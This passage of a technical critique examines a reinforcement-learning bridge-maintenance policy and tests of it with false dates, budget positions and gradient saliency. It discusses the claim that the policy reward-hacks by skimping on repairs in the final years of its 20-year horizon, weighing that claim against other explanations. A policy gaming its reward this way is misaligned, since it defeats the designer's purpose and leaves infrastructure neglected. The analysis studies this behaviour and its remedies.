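Suppose an untouched bridge drops one level with probability 0.3 each year. A bridge in condition 9 then falls to 6 within three years with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. If we merge 7, 8 and 9 into one state and keep the average time spent there at ten years, the bridge leaves that state with probability 0.1 each year. The probability of leaving within three years is then 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, about ten times as high. Because the merged state doesn't record how far the bridge has already decayed, a policy trained on the smaller model might spend heavily on bridges that are almost new.

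### A false position in the budget cycle

In the second test, Gross fixed the position in the budget cycle at one value and computed the probability that the budget ever reaches zero:

| Position shown to the policy | Probability of using up the budget | About one run in |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.17 · 10⁻⁶ | 850,000 |
| Always 0 | 1.43 · 10⁻⁷ | 7 million |
| Always 1 | 1.49 · 10⁻⁶ | 670,000 |
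| Always 2 | 4.89 · 10⁻⁶ | 200,000 |
| Always 3 | 4.16 · 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 million |

Gross expected that a policy that anticipates the new budget would spend freely in position 3, the last year of the cycle. The probability is low there, so he suggests that the policy has not learned to exploit the budget reload.

The policy may, however, have learned the budget cycle quite well. In position 3, the model refills the budget before deducting that year's costs, so the repairs come out of the new money. Position 2 is therefore the last chance to spend the old money, and the probability peaks there.

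The evidence is weak either way. All five probabilities are close to Storm's default precision of one in a million, so the calculation is worth repeating with exact fractions. The test also gives the policy many impossible dates. In training, year 5 always came with position 1, but in the test it may come with position 3, and the network's response to such a combination may be unrelated to budgeting.

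Gross interprets the near-zero probabilities as a sign of conservative spending, but overspending could produce them too. When the policy chooses repairs it can't afford, COOL-MC's alphabetical rule replaces them with `a0_0_0`, which means no work on any bridge. The policy's most common choice, in 33.6% of states, is minor maintenance on bridges 1 and 2 and major maintenance on bridge 3, at a total cost of 4 units. After two such years, 2 units are left. If the policy made the same choice again, the tool would cancel all work for that year and the budget would stay at 2.

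Gross replaced all minor maintenance with major maintenance, which raised the cost of that common choice to 6 units. The probability of using up the budget rose only to 2.2 · 10⁻⁵, which fits either explanation. Counting the states in which the policy chooses something it can't afford would show which explanation is right and whether cancelled repairs cause some of the failures.

### Always the last four years

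In the third test, Gross mapped each year y to 16 + (y mod 4), so the policy always received a date in the final budget cycle. Year 5, for example, became year 17. Unlike the previous test, this one kept the date consistent with the position in the cycle. The failure probability rose from 0.0355 to 0.07535, but it matched the baseline when the false dates came from any of the other four cycles.

Gross concludes that the policy has learned to save on maintenance near the end. He calls this a form of reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose.

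The reward encourages such behaviour. If the year's work costs c units, the policy earns 1 − c/12 points, but it earns nothing for a step that ends the run. The step from year 19 to year 20 always ends the run, so it earns no points whatever the policy does. If all three bridges are in condition 4 or better at year 16, none can fail before that last step, so a policy that stops all maintenance earns the full 3 points still available. Any repair in years 16 to 18 lowers its score.

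Other researchers have seen the same effect. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated one-legged robot that received the remaining time as an input. It learned to throw itself forward at the end to gain distance, although it then fell over. The effect can also occur without learning. Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising for the long game*, report that energy planning models make more short-sighted choices near the end of their planning period.

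A related problem occurs when a policy gives too little weight to the distant future. *Planning or Learning* (2026) reports that one common algorithm, DQN, consistently stopped maintaining its assets because they lasted longer than the period it effectively took into account. This is unlikely to explain the bridge policy, whose discount factor of 0.99 per year leaves a reward 20 years away with 82% of its weight.

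### What the other four cycles show

The runs with earlier dates show that a wrong date does not by itself make the policy dangerous. They are also evidence against unfamiliar combinations of inputs as the explanation, which was a problem with the sepsis tests. A bridge that starts in condition 7 or above can't be below condition 4 by year 3. When the policy is always given a date from the first cycle, it is therefore given some pairings of badly worn bridges and early dates that could not have occurred in training, but the failure probability didn't change.

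The control also weakens the practical importance of Gross's finding. In those four runs, the policy didn't receive a final date even in the real years 16 to 19. If neglect in those years caused many of the baseline failures, hiding the date should have lowered the failure probability, unless the false dates did as much harm earlier. The 3.55% therefore seems to come from decisions before year 16. This makes sense because a bridge in condition 5 or better at year 16 can't fail by year 20, even without repairs. Most of the harm from late neglect would come after the period the model covers.

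The control can't show why the final dates are harmful. Gross infers neglect from the rise in failures, and at least three other mechanisms could produce the same rise:

- The network has no reason to prefer any action in year 19, because all of them earn nothing. Its choices there may be arbitrary. The false dates make it act as if in year 19 once every four years.
- It may spend too much. At the real end of the run, there is no next budget to protect. In the test, expensive work in a supposed year 19 comes out of the money for the following three years, and the tool may then cancel repairs that the policy can no longer afford.
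- Some combinations may be unfamiliar after all. In training, the network saw late dates only with bridges that had survived at least 16 years. The control tested strange combinations with early dates, and the network may handle those better.

There is also some evidence against deliberate saving. In about 64% of runs no bridge ever becomes poor, so at year 16 the policy could stop all maintenance without losing any reward. But the network doesn't choose `a0_0_0` in any state of the chain, so if it exploits the end of the run, it does so only partly.

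The most direct test would leave the dates correct and compare what the policy spends in years 12 to 15 with what it spends in years 16 to 19, on bridges in the same condition and with the same budget. If it spends less in the later years, Gross is right. Otherwise, the failures under false dates have another cause. Storm can compute expected costs as well as probabilities, so this test needs no new method.

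Whichever explanation is correct, the remedy is to include the value of the years after the end. Pardo and colleagues added the estimated value of the last state to the reward whenever a time limit ended the run. With this change, a robot trained in 200-step episodes kept hopping for a million steps. Energy planners similarly add the equipment's remaining value at the end of the modelled period, though Ruiz Manuel and colleagues note that this only reduces the distortion. An operator of the existing bridge policy could more simply avoid giving it any date after year 15, since earlier dates leave the failure probability unchanged.

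### Ranking the inputs by gradient

Gross also ranked the inputs by gradient saliency. If y is the network's output and fᵢ is one of its inputs, the saliency of that input in a given state is

|∂y / ∂fᵢ|,

the size of the change in output per unit of change in the input, for a very small change. He averaged this over the 22,394 states that the policy can reach. The last two columns of the table are an addition, to show what happens if each average is multiplied by the input's range in the model.

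| Input | Mean saliency | Standard deviation | Range of the input | Mean times range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2.530 | 7.909 | 20 | 50.6 |
| Position in budget cycle | 2.410 | 5.013 | 3 | 7.2 |
| Condition of bridge 1 | 2.089 | 2.265 | 9 | 18.8 |
| Remaining budget | 1.457 | 1.108 | 10 | 14.6 |
| Condition of bridge 2 | 1.278 | 2.102 | 9 | 11.5 |
| Condition of bridge 3 | 0.882 | 1.138 | 9 | 7.9 |
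| Starting flag | 0.636 | 0.725 | 1 | 0.6 |

Bridge 1 ranks well above the other two bridges in saliency, yet replacing its exact condition with three levels did not make failures more likely. The year ranks first, but false dates from four of the five budget cycles did not affect safety either. An input can evidently have a high saliency without the policy's safety depending on its exact value.

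One reason is that the network's output can change without changing the action. Suppose the network scores major maintenance at 10 and minor maintenance at 4, and a slightly worse rating raises the score for minor maintenance by 2. The saliency is high, but the policy still picks major maintenance.

Even a different action may lead to the same outcome. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) describe a car that follows road signs. The first sign makes it turn right, but the route to the left is just as long, so the sign changes the car's behaviour but not the distance it travels. Similarly, a bridge in condition 8 may survive the next few years with either kind of maintenance. A model-checked failure probability accounts for all later steps, while a gradient covers only the decision in one state.

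The gradient can also miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 instead of 1 if x were 0. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) explains that plain gradients measure how sensitive the output is to an input, not how much the input contributed to the result.

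The ranking also depends on the choice of units. One unit is a twentieth of the range for the year but a third of the range for the position in the budget cycle, and multiplying each slope by the feature's range moves the position in the cycle from second place to sixth. These products are not a better measure of importance, since a slope at one point is a poor guide to the effect of a change across the whole range. Units can't explain the result for bridge 1, because all three bridges use the same scale.

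The two results for bridge 1 don't strictly contradict each other. The policy may respond strongly to whether the bridge is in good, middling or bad condition, and the three-level map preserves that distinction. To show that the ranking is wrong about safety, one would have to apply the same coarse ratings to bridges 2 and 3 and find that doing so for one of them raises the failure probability more than it does for bridge 1.

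### Does the policy overlook bridge 3?

Gross then looked only at states where one bridge was in bad condition and the other two were in fair or good condition. When bridge 1 was in bad condition, its condition had the highest saliency. When bridge 2 was in bad condition, bridge 1's condition still ranked first and bridge 2's ranked third. When bridge 3 was in bad condition, its condition ranked only sixth. He concludes that the policy is biased towards bridge 1 and may not maintain bridge 3 properly.

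The policy's actions suggest a less worrying explanation. Its most common choice gives bridge 3 major maintenance and the other two only minor maintenance. If the policy repairs bridge 3 heavily whatever its rating, the gradient for that rating, and so its saliency, will be small. The low saliency would then reflect consistent maintenance, though some of the money may be wasted. Using Storm to compute the probability that each bridge is the first to fail would show whether bridge 3 is at greater risk.

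Researchers often omit such checks. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 46 claims about the behaviour of game-playing agents that rested on saliency maps, only three of which had further experimental evidence. One popular claim was that an agent playing Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, had learned to aim at gaps in the wall. When Atrey and colleagues moved the gap, the high saliency did not move with it. They recommend using saliency to form hypotheses and testing these by changing the environment. Gross's false dates test the year in this way, but he has no equivalent test for bridge 3.

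### From a small model to other environments

Gross suggests that a small model could help debug policies trained in much larger environments. He thinks faults such as the response to late dates are properties of the policy and may also appear in similar environments. He studied only one policy, in the model it was trained on, so this is a conjecture.

It is partly true by definition, because the network responds to the same observation in the same way everywhere, but the consequences can be very different. Real bridges are still standing after year 20. If an operator restarted the calendar then, bridges neglected in the last four years would enter the next period in worse condition, and some would fail. In the 20-year model, the policy's response to late dates appears to do almost no harm when those dates are correct, so the model could make this fault look much less serious than it is.

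The absence of a fault carries over even less reliably. A policy that passes every test in a small model may fail in a slightly different one, just as the taxi networks behaved identically over five jobs but not over seven.

The bridge model's decay rates for conditions 1 to 3 are invented, so a first check of Gross's conjecture would be to vary them and repeat the test with false dates. If the final dates roughly doubled the failure probability at every plausible rate, that would be some reason to expect the same fault in a model built from real inspection data.
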